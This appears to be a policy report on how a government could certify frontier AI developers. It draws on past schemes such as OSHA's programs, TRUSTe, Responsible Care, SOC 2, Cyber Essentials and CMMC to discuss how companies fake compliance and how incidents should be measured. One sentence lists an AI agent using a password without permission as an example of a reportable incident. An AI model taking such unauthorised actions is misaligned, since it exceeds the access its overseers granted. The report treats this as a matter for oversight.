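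Food auditors failed at Blakely and Jensen Farms even though they could draw on well-established science. Microbiologists know which bacteria to look for, and two competent laboratories testing the same contaminated sample will usually both find them. Engineers can measure how much heat it takes to kill salmonella and check that a roaster reaches it. AI evaluators have no equally settled methods, and AI developers have no step that removes a dangerous ability as reliably as heat kills bacteria.

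Public health officials also learn about harm without relying on the company that caused it. Doctors and laboratories must by law report certain infections, and genetic tests can match bacteria from patients in different states to a swab from one food plant. By contrast, a company that receives malicious software usually cannot tell which AI model wrote it, or whether one did. The developer may have the only logs that would show this, and if it doesn't check them, the incident may never be counted.

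Recalls also work differently for AI models than for food. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, much faster than supermarkets can clear their shelves. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so a certifier would have to be surer that an open-weight model is safe before it is released.

### How to find out whether an AI certificate predicts incidents

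The Los Angeles study shows how easily a badge can get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, a regulator would need incident reports from both certified and uncertified developers, using the same definitions. It would also need to know how much people used each model, because a developer with ten times as many users will probably have more incidents even if it is more careful. Certifiers would have to keep the detailed scores of every applicant, including those that failed.

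Catastrophes are too rare to show whether certification reduces them. Suppose certified and uncertified models get equal use, and incidents are independent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 70 incidents in total to have a good chance of detecting that certification halves the rate, and more than 600 if it cuts the rate by only a fifth. The real numbers would be higher because one flaw can cause many incidents at once.

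The regulator would therefore have to collect reports of less serious events, such as a filter that failed for a day or an agent that used a password without permission. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports only for critical safety incidents, which should be much less common. Careful developers may also find and report more of the less serious events than careless ones, and so look worse. Outside researchers could correct for some of this by testing every developer's public models in the same way and counting the failures themselves.

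Careful companies may be more likely to apply, so comparing certified developers with the rest would not be enough. Comparing companies that barely passed with those that barely failed would help, since they should otherwise be similar. That would again require a program with many smaller developers. Researchers should also check whether incidents fell just as much among developers outside the program, as Ho and colleagues did with the counties around Los Angeles.

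A regulator could also run a quicker check, one that New York's restaurant grades failed. Six months after the first assessment, a different team would reassess a sample of certified developers without seeing their first scores. If developers with high first scores did no better the second time than those with low ones, the regulator would know within a year that the grade was not measuring anything lasting, well before it had enough incidents to study.

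## Whether voluntary badges attract careful companies and change what they do

If certified developers have fewer incidents than others, it may be because careful companies are the ones that apply, or because companies become more careful in order to earn the badge. Economists call the first effect selection and the second treatment.

Suppose five careful developers have two incidents a year each and five careless ones have six each. If only the careful ones join a scheme, certified companies will have a third as many incidents as the rest, but the total will stay at 40 a year unless customers move to the certified companies.

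### When faking a badge pays

A voluntary badge separates careful developers from careless ones only if it costs careless developers more to get. Suppose a badge brings any developer $10 million in extra sales. A careful developer already does what the standard requires, so it gains the full $10 million, ignoring the audit fee. A careless developer can fake compliance for $2 million, for instance by reporting tests it never ran. If the certifier finds out, the developer loses the badge and pays a $30 million penalty.

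If *p* is the chance of exposure, the average gain from faking, in millions of dollars, is:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* − 2 = 8 − 40*p*

The developer can expect to profit from faking whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 percent. It can expect to gain $4 million if the chance is 10 percent and lose $4 million if it is 30 percent.

A more valuable badge is also more tempting to fake. If the badge were worth $20 million, faking it would be profitable as long as the chance of exposure was below 36 percent. To lower that threshold back to 20 percent, the government would have to raise the penalty to $70 million.

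A careless developer could also reform and earn the badge honestly. The table shows the most profitable choice for a developer that could reform for $6 million and for one that would need $15 million.

| Chance of exposure | Badge worth $10m, reform costs $6m | Badge worth $10m, reform costs $15m | Badge worth $20m, reform costs $6m | Badge worth $20m, reform costs $15m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fakes | Fakes | Fakes | Fakes |
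| 15% | Reforms | Fakes | Reforms | Fakes |
| 25% | Reforms | Stays out | Reforms | Fakes |
| 30% | Reforms | Stays out | Reforms | Reforms |

When inspection is weak, both developers cheat regardless of the badge's value. If the chance of exposure is 25 percent, doubling the reward leads a company that would have stayed out to cheat, whereas at 30 percent it leads the same company to reform. A government that wants to offer a large reward should therefore improve inspection first.

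Inspection also has to be accurate. With the same $30 million penalty, careful developers would lose money by applying if certifiers wrongly accused them more than 25 percent of the time. This is a real danger in AI because competent evaluators can disagree about the same model.

### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The closest American precedent for a government badge that recognizes good conduct is probably the Voluntary Protection Programs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, set them up in 1982 to recognize worksites with exemplary safety. OSHA approves the worksites itself, so companies do not choose or pay a private auditor.

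GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) lists what a site needs to join: a safety management system in place for at least a year, injury and illness rates below its industry's average, and no willful violations in the previous three years. Three to five OSHA staff, sometimes helped by volunteers from other member sites, spend about four days interviewing people, walking through the site and checking its injury records. OSHA reviews sites at the top level, Star, every three to five years. Members are exempt from routine inspections, but OSHA still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

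OSHA officials told GAO that the best evidence for the programs was that members' injury rates averaged about 50 percent below those of their industries. But a site needs a below-average rate to get in, so members could have lower rates even if joining changed nothing. OSHA had not compared members with similar sites outside the programs. It had paid Gallup to survey the members, but only 34 percent completed the questionnaire and nobody validated their answers.

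The injury rates were also unreliable. The rate a site had reported differed from the rate in OSHA's own review at 35 percent of the sites where GAO could compare the two. One site reported a rate of zero for a period in which OSHA calculated 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees said that managers used the rate requirement to press workers not to report injuries. An AI badge that rewarded developers for having few incidents could create the same pressure on their staff.

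OSHA rarely took the badge away. In 2007, 12 percent of sites had a three-year average injury and illness rate above their industry's on at least one measure. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA placed five of those sites on conditional status for a year, and five others withdrew. It let 17 stay until their next scheduled review and was still investigating the other three. One site kept its Star status after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

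The programs covered more than 885,000 workers by the end of 2008, so the deaths do not show that member sites were unusually dangerous. But a company that expects to keep its badge even after a fatal accident has little to fear from exposure. OSHA also had a reason to be lenient that was unrelated to fees. Its national office gave each region a yearly target for new sites, and membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA promised to address the problems after GAO published its findings.

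Exemption from inspections is a risky reward because sites that expect to fail an inspection gain most from avoiding one. Mexico's Clean Industry Program has this problem, since certified companies can effectively delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). Protection from lawsuits has the same problem because it helps most the developers that expect to be sued. Extra sales are a safer reward because careless developers do not obviously gain more from them than careful ones.

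### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. To get the seal, a site described its own practices, paid up to $7,999 a year and agreed to take part in a complaints process. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

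*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. The data came from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that arrived, then installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4 percent proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it.

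Edelman also derives a simple condition that a seal must meet to be informative:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For a seal to indicate that a site is trustworthy, trustworthy sites must hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's counts, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a customer who saw the seal and knew nothing else should have trusted the site slightly less.

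Edelman's result held when he looked only at sites with forms and downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's privacy rules did not cover, such as spyware in downloads. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, few customers would expect a trust seal on the website of Direct Revenue, whose advertising software could install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver. Customers may likewise assume that a "responsible developer" badge covers more than it does.

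TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. If so, joining had some effect, but rewording a privacy policy would count as a change.

Sites with the seal had little reason to fear losing it, because TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. Edelman's yearly counts suggest that between 7 and 53 of TRUSTe's members were untrustworthy at any time from 1999 to 2006, so an untrustworthy site's chance of losing the seal was roughly 1 percent a year. In the example above, faking is profitable whenever that chance is below 20 percent.

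TRUSTe's membership also got worse. None of the 28 sites it certified as of January 1998 later tested as untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of its 1,554 sites in January 2006 did. Edelman judged every site by its recent conduct, so the increase reflects who joined, not how members changed. Respectable companies gave the seal a good reputation, which less respectable ones could then benefit from until customers noticed. The same could happen to an AI badge if careful developers join first.

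In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe said these were less than 10 percent of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Under the final order the FTC (2015) approved in March, TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review.

MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reported that advocacy groups called this amount "far too low to deter future violations." The FTC answered that the amount was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. A certifier that must return only part of its fees, and only if caught, can still profit by skipping reviews.

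A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did somewhat better. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal (about 1 percent) were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to be confident that the seal was informative, and the advantage disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads. Applicants also faced a backlog and slow approval, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the program to new applicants.

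### Responsible Care

A chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The US chemical makers' trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and reported their own progress.

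King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much. A company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, possibly because a company with a poor record has more to gain from looking responsible.

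After 1990, members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself over time. Few companies joined or left during the study, which limited the method's ability to detect a difference. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement while doing no better than its competitors.

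Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that selection could have biased the simple comparison in either direction. The program would look worse than it was if companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted advice, and better than it was if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway.

They looked for something that pushes a company to join but does not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on Dow Chemical in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join without changing how much its Louisiana plant pollutes. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program.

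The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members with similar nonmembers, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest a benefit, but they differ so much that its true size is very uncertain.

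Companies may have responded differently because an explosion destroys their own equipment and makes the news, while much pollution harms people who never learn where it came from. If so, an AI badge would help most with problems that already cost developers money, such as stolen model weights, and least with harm to outsiders.

From 2005 the association required members to get certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results suggest that adding an outside certifier may not be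 enough. If the standard lets a company choose its own targets, the certifier can confirm only that the company has targets.

Responsible Care did help the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, advertises that Responsible Care companies have a worker safety rate five times better than US manufacturing as a whole. But the council also says that injury rates are far lower in chemical manufacturing generally, so a fair comparison would be with chemical companies outside the program.

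### ISO 14001

The evidence is more favorable for ISO 14001, an international standard for how organizations manage their effects on the environment. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which certification correlated with having environmental management practices, and having those practices correlated with improved environmental performance.

These findings suggest that the certificate, unlike TRUSTe's seal, usually reflects good practices. They do not establish that certification reduces pollution, because competent managers could be the reason a company has good practices, low emissions and a certificate. Certification may not even be positively correlated with performance, although each is positively correlated with good practices. If both of those correlations are 0.5, the correlation between certification and performance could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

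Cihon and colleagues also report that some studies found companies with higher revenue more likely to follow a standard in practice, because they could afford to. Frontier developers can afford to as well, but a company may follow one part of a standard in practice and another only on paper, particularly if its managers disagree about whether the standard matters.

### What the better schemes had in common

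The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies regulate themselves, may be the most encouraging example. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. A powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed the institute. The institute twice shared its own assessment of a member with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Nuclear companies also faced less competition than chemical companies, so they were less likely to lose customers by spending money on safety.

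BBBOnLine and the nuclear institute both collected evidence beyond what applicants said about themselves, while TRUSTe and the early Responsible Care program relied mostly on companies' own reports. But an inspection changes behavior only if a bad result has consequences for the company. OSHA sent its own staff to every site, yet it let most sites that had a death keep the badge.

The standard also has to require something specific, because a requirement for "ongoing reduction" of risk would be as easy to satisfy as the chemical industry's pollution code. Outside certification failed to improve Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, which suggests that designers should get the standard right before they spend much on auditors.

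Strict schemes tend to stay small. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006, while the stricter BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates in total. This is less of a drawback for frontier AI, where a certifier might have only six applicants and could spend months on each.

### Six developers and their promises

As Ball notes, only a few companies build frontier systems. Six signed the White House Accord. In an industry this small, each company has more reason to care about the others' conduct, because a disaster at one could bring regulation for all of them. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

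AI developers compete fiercely, and no agency has the authority over them that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over power plants. Their small number also makes a badge hard to evaluate, because when almost every company in an industry joins a program at about the same time, too few are left outside it to compare them with.

A badge's value depends on which customers require it. Hospitals, banks and government agencies are the most likely to, but there appears to be no public count of how many require a safety certificate from a frontier developer. If too few do, a badge could attract as little interest as Malta's did. A developer that sells to none of them would have no reason to fake compliance or to reform.

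Companies' record on earlier voluntary promises gives some idea of how they behave when breaking one carries little or no penalty. OpenAI's pilot for outside evaluators gave them less access than Sam Altman had publicly pledged. The shortfall was almost certain to be exposed, but the only penalty was some bad publicity. One broken promise is weak evidence of how often all six companies keep their word, but it suggests that publicity alone may not be enough to make them do so.

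The accord will provide more evidence once its signatories have hired their auditors. The most informative evidence would be whether a company delays a release or spends money because of what its auditor finds.

### How to separate selection from treatment

A state could find out what joining a badge program changes by running a lottery among smaller developers. Suppose it offers to pay the certification fee for 100 developers chosen at random from a list of 200. Eighty of those offered the payment apply, as do 20 of the other 100. A year later, outside inspectors find skipped safety tests at 30 of the 100 developers that received the offer and at 50 of the other 100.

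The lottery makes the two groups alike at the start, so the offer must have caused most of the 20-point difference. The offer raised participation by 60 points. Dividing 20 by 60 shows that, among companies that joined because of the offer, joining reduced the share that skip tests by about 33 percentage points. A researcher would need about 90 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large.

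Inspectors should also record how each company behaved before the lottery. If the developers that apply without a subsidy were already skipping fewer tests than the rest, the badge attracts careful companies, but if they were skipping more, it attracts less careful ones, as TRUSTe's seal did.

Six frontier developers are too few for a lottery, but the government could have outsiders start recording the developers' skipped tests, late reports and broken promises at least a year before it issues any badges. People could then see later whether anything changed. The government could also plant flaws for certifiers to find, to estimate how likely they are to catch real ones. If certifiers caught only one planted flaw in ten, officials should pay for more surprise checks before making the badge more valuable.

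## What cybersecurity certification shows about keeping criteria up to date

Cybersecurity certifiers have a harder job than food safety certifiers. The temperature that kills salmonella stays the same from year to year, but software makers change their products every month and attackers look for whatever the last round of tests missed. AI certifiers will face both problems, so cybersecurity is the closest precedent for keeping a certificate's criteria up to date.

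### What each scheme checks

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who does it | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | A government-licensed laboratory | Usually up to five years |
| SOC 2 | A company's own list of security controls | An accounting firm the company hires | Covers a past period; customers usually want a new report each year |
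| Payment-card standard | Controls around card data | An approved assessor, or the company itself if it is small | One year |
| Cyber Essentials | Five basic protections | The company, with an outside reviewer; the Plus level adds a technical audit | One year |
| CMMC | Controls that protect US defense information | The company, a private assessor or the government, depending on the level | One or three years, with a yearly affirmation |

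Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker lists what its product protects against, a laboratory tests those claims, and a national body issues the certificate. Seven levels indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At the lowest level, it mainly tests whether the product works as described. At the fourth, it also reviews the design and at least some of the source code. The seventh requires a formal mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level means more evidence for the maker's claims, but those claims can still be modest. For example, Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached the fourth level in 2002 against requirements written for well-managed offices whose users were not hostile.

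SOC 2 and the payment-card standard cover companies instead of products. A SOC 2 report evaluates a company's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy, as Workplace Privacy Report explains. The company chooses the controls, and an accountant gives an opinion on them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. The payment-card standard, which the major card companies created in 2004, gives companies less choice. It contains hundreds of detailed requirements, and a shop that ignores them can face fines or lose the ability to take cards.

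Britain's Cyber Essentials requires much less. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*, the basic level centers on five technical areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Defense Department's scheme for its contractors. Level 1 requires a self-assessment of basic protections. Level 2 requires 110 practices, and Level 3 adds more for the most sensitive programs and government staff do the assessment, according to GovDataHosting's *CMMC Phase 2 Starts November 10*.

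### Whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches

The most impressive figures come from Cyber Essentials. NCSC, the British agency that writes its standard, reported that certified organizations were 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, a number that came from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. An earlier figure of 80 percent compared certified organizations with others that held the same policy but no certificate, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

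Comparing organizations with the same policy helps, but the two groups still differ. Certified organizations are a small, self-selected group. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate in February 2024. Many of them probably already took security seriously. Some may also have claimed less because they forgot about insurance they had not paid for separately. The claims data do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check either explanation.

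Evidence from suppliers whose customers require the certificate is more useful than the insurance figures, because those suppliers did not simply volunteer. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that organizations that require it had fewer incidents involving their suppliers. St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, reported about 80 percent fewer incidents after requiring Cyber Essentials Plus across some 2,800 partner businesses, though it may have made other improvements at the same time.

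In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had been found to comply with the payment-card industry's security standard at the time of its breach. Heartland Payment Systems had passed its assessment in 2008, the same year thieves broke into its systems and stole data on about 130 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from the list of compliant companies after the breach came to light.

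If investigators search hundreds of requirements after every breach, they will usually find one that the company missed. That means little unless they know how many other companies would fail the same search. Verizon, which sells payment-card assessments and investigates breaches, gave a partial answer in its 2015 compliance report. Only 28.6 percent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment, so most companies that had not been breached would have failed too.

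Target, the American retailer, passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013. Two months later, attackers got into its network with a refrigeration contractor's login and then stole about 40 million card numbers. Target's security software had raised alarms about the malware, but staff did not act in time. An assessor can confirm that a company has monitoring software without learning whether staff will respond to its alarms.

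Serious flaws have gone undetected in products with Common Criteria certificates, even at high levels. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that widely used Infineon security chips generated weak encryption keys, so an attacker could work out some of the secret keys from the public ones. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at the fifth level, and certification had not revealed it. This does not show that certified chips are worse than others, since researchers study important chips more closely.

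There appears to be no public comparison of breach rates for companies with and without SOC 2 reports, and CMMC is too new to have one. Defense contractors must already report cyber incidents, so the Defense Department could eventually produce good evidence by comparing contractors that passed an outside assessment with similar ones that assessed themselves.

### The allegations against Delve

A certificate is worthless if nobody did the checking. TRUSTe's skipped reviews are a proven example from privacy certification. In March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), made a more extreme allegation in *Delve*, accusing the startup Delve of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Delve sold software that promised to get companies through SOC 2 and other assessments quickly. It was worth $300 million at the time, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

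The accusation rests largely on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) says an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance. Some customers had paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for packages covering several standards, far less than specialist auditors usually charge.

Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard templates. Templates could easily explain identical descriptions of a firewall, but they would be a poor explanation for identical test results that existed before any testing. No court or regulator appears to have settled the matter, but several customers have announced they are moving to competitors.

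Part of the problem is that a startup needs the report to close a sale, and the customer's purchasing department may only check that it exists, so a bad report can serve the startup as well as a good one. An accreditor could look for warning signs without repeating every audit by comparing the wording across an auditor's reports, checking whether the auditor ever finds a problem, and checking whether the fee would cover the hours of work the report describes. Certifiers of AI developers should have to give the accreditor their reports and fee records from the start.

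### How a certificate goes out of date

Microsoft's 2002 certificate covered Windows 2000 with a particular service pack and one additional patch (a small update that fixes a flaw). In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in several versions of Windows, including the certified one. Customers could keep the certified version and remain vulnerable to the worm, or install Microsoft's fix and no longer have exactly the version the laboratory had tested.

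This is the worst way for a certification scheme to go wrong, because a rule that requires certified products can discourage people from fixing them. But a certificate can also go out of date when the product stays the same. Attackers may discover a new method, as they did with Windows, or the standard may fall behind. When the Pentagon paused part of CMMC in July 2026, it was still enforcing Revision 2 of the underlying security requirements, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published Revision 3 more than two years earlier. The Pentagon had a reason to wait, since contractors had spent years preparing for the old version, but the same reason will apply to every future revision.

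CDEI describes a trade-off in cybersecurity certification between how detailed a certificate is and how long it tends to stay valid. For example, a statement that a phone has no known serious flaws may be false within days. A statement that the phone's maker has a process for fixing flaws could stay true for years, but it gives the customer much less information.

Cyber Essentials partly avoids the problem of outdated criteria by generally requiring organizations to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of the fixes' release. The rule doesn't name specific versions or flaws, so it also applies to flaws discovered after it was written. It is still specific enough for an assessor to check, but it only covers flaws for which the software maker has released a fix.

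#### Surveillance, re-certification and monitoring

A certifier can check again before a certificate expires. Certificates for information-security management typically last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each year between full assessments. For physical products, a certifier can test samples taken from the market, which are much more informative than samples chosen by the manufacturer. The FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, has asked what share of certified radio equipment its certifiers should have to sample each year and how they should explain their choices.

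A major change can also trigger a new assessment. Under Common Criteria, the maker describes each change and its likely effect on security. The certifying body can extend the certificate for a minor change, but a major one requires new testing. The payment-card standard requires security scans and penetration tests after significant changes. The maker has an incentive to call its changes minor, so a certifier needs to check some of those classifications.

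The European Union's newer version of Common Criteria, in use since 2025, lets laboratories assess a maker's patching process in advance. The maker can then release certain urgent fixes without waiting for another evaluation. This removes much of the conflict between keeping a product certified and keeping it secure.

The third remedy is continuous monitoring. FedRAMP, the US program for approving cloud services for federal agencies, has long required providers to scan their systems every month and report unresolved flaws. Monitoring works well for facts that software can check, such as whether a server has the latest patch, but is much less useful for learning whether staff would respond to an alarm. The Delve allegations are also a warning that evidence collected by software can be as false as evidence typed by hand.

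#### How often to renew

A simple calculation shows how much renewal periods matter. Suppose certified products stop meeting the standard at a constant rate *r*, and each renewal catches every one that has. If certifiers issue certificates steadily, and each lasts for a time *T*, the share that are wrong on any given day is:

1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

The table uses an invented rate of 5 percent a month.

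| Time between checks | Share of valid certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Five years | 68% |
| Three years | 54% |
| One year | 25% |
| Three months | 7% |
| One month | 2% |

When products change this fast, choosing between three and five years hardly matters, because most badges would be wrong either way. At a rate of 0.5 percent a month, 14 percent of badges would be wrong with a five-year period and 8 percent with a three-year period, which a regulator might reasonably accept for a simple device. The right period therefore depends on the monthly rate, which a scheme can measure but its designers usually have to guess.

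### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The US government has spent more than three years trying to launch a consumer badge for cybersecurity. The Biden administration announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023 for internet-connected household products, such as cameras and baby monitors. A QR code on the label would link to information on how to set up the device safely and how long its maker promises to provide security updates. Manufacturers could choose whether to take part.

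The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) owns the mark, but private label administrators decide which products may carry it, using results from testing laboratories. One of them, the lead administrator, also recommends standards and tests to the FCC. In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, an American product-safety company, as lead administrator, according to *FCC Announces Administrators for IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* (2024).

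The program stopped six months later. The FCC, now under Chairman Brendan Carr, was worried that UL had testing sites in China and a joint venture with a Chinese firm (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator*, 2026). Anne Neuberger, a former senior cybersecurity official under Biden, argued that the FCC could simply require UL to test equipment outside China (Nextgov/FCW, *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program*, 2026). Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, also thought the concern was easy to address (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*). UL withdrew on December 19, 2025.

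The FCC had conditionally approved 11 label administrators by then, but they could not start without a lead administrator and agreed tests. In April 2026 it chose the ioXt Alliance, a US nonprofit that certifies connected devices, as lead administrator. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) states that the government will pay nothing. The label administrators must share the costs, and ioXt "accepts the risk of loss." This makes the national program fragile, because it relies on a nonprofit that depends on fees from a badge nobody can yet buy.

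FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty took charge of the Cyber Trust Mark rollout this October and hopes labeled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta (2026), in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says the security requirements, test methods and public registry still have to be worked out.

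The FCC is also deciding how long a certificate should last. A committee of interested parties recommended five years, to save manufacturers the expense of renewing more often. The FCC bureau in charge prefers three, because it fears that five would leave consumers with "outdated cybersecurity protections." It may require more frequent checks for baby monitors, security cameras and children's products. The public has until December 23 to comment, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Manufacturers would have to meet the current requirements at each renewal, so the length of a certificate determines how quickly new criteria apply to products already certified.

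Manufacturers may still decide the label isn't worth having, since its main benefit is that shoppers might prefer products that carry it. The FCC refused to give participants a safe harbor or to override state law, and Wiley warns that a company could face lawsuits over what the label implies about its product.

Such a badge is possible despite the delays, since Singapore launched a similar label in 2020. But the American program relied on one lead administrator whose departure could stop it, and an AI badge would be at least as vulnerable to disputes about China or a change of president. A government should have at least two bodies ready to do the lead administrator's job, and should publish usable criteria before it announces the badge.

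### Contracts and the False Claims Act

Contractors have a much stronger reason to take part in CMMC, since a company without the required level cannot win the contract. The Pentagon began requiring self-assessments in November 2025, and outside assessments were to become mandatory for many contracts a year later.

CMMC had too few assessors. GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* reported that up to 70,000 contractors might need an assessment, but fewer than 100 firms were approved to do them. If each firm finished two assessments a week, the work would take almost seven years. About six months before the deadline, only 1,042 companies had a Level 2 certificate (Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026)).

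On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, attributes the suspension to prohibitive costs and the shortage of assessors. Self-assessments continue, and BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026) describes the pause as temporary. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Companies that paid early for an assessment have reason to regret it, which will make it harder for the Pentagon to persuade anyone to prepare for the next deadline.

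A contractor that lies about its compliance takes a serious risk even without outside assessors. One of its senior officials must affirm every year that it still complies. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

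MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, settled such a case for $4.6 million in March 2025, of which the whistleblower received $851,000. In 2021 the company had given itself a score of 104 on the Pentagon's security scale, which runs from −203 to 110. The next year an outside consultant calculated the true score as −142. MORSECORP did not correct its score with the Pentagon until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

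An ordinary customer could not have seen that score, and a certifier might have visited only once in three years. People inside the company knew it, and one of them received a payment under the law for reporting it. Paying insiders to report is especially relevant to what Cihon and colleagues call Potemkin attributes, which outsiders cannot detect however long they watch.

The law applies only where federal money is involved, so it would not cover a company that displays a false badge but sells nothing to the government. Honest mistakes do not count as fraud. The government must also show that a statement was false, which was fairly easy with a score of −142 but would be very hard with a promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model.

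### Applying this to AI developers

The government could give an AI badge some of CMMC's force by writing its criteria into federal contracts. A developer would affirm each year that it had run named tests before every release and reported the results in full. An employee who knew the developer had skipped a test could then bring a False Claims Act case. The government could do this before there are enough auditors, and the number of contractors would be manageable because only a few companies build frontier models. But a developer with few federal contracts would have little to lose, and damages based on the government's loss might be tiny compared with the harm to the public.

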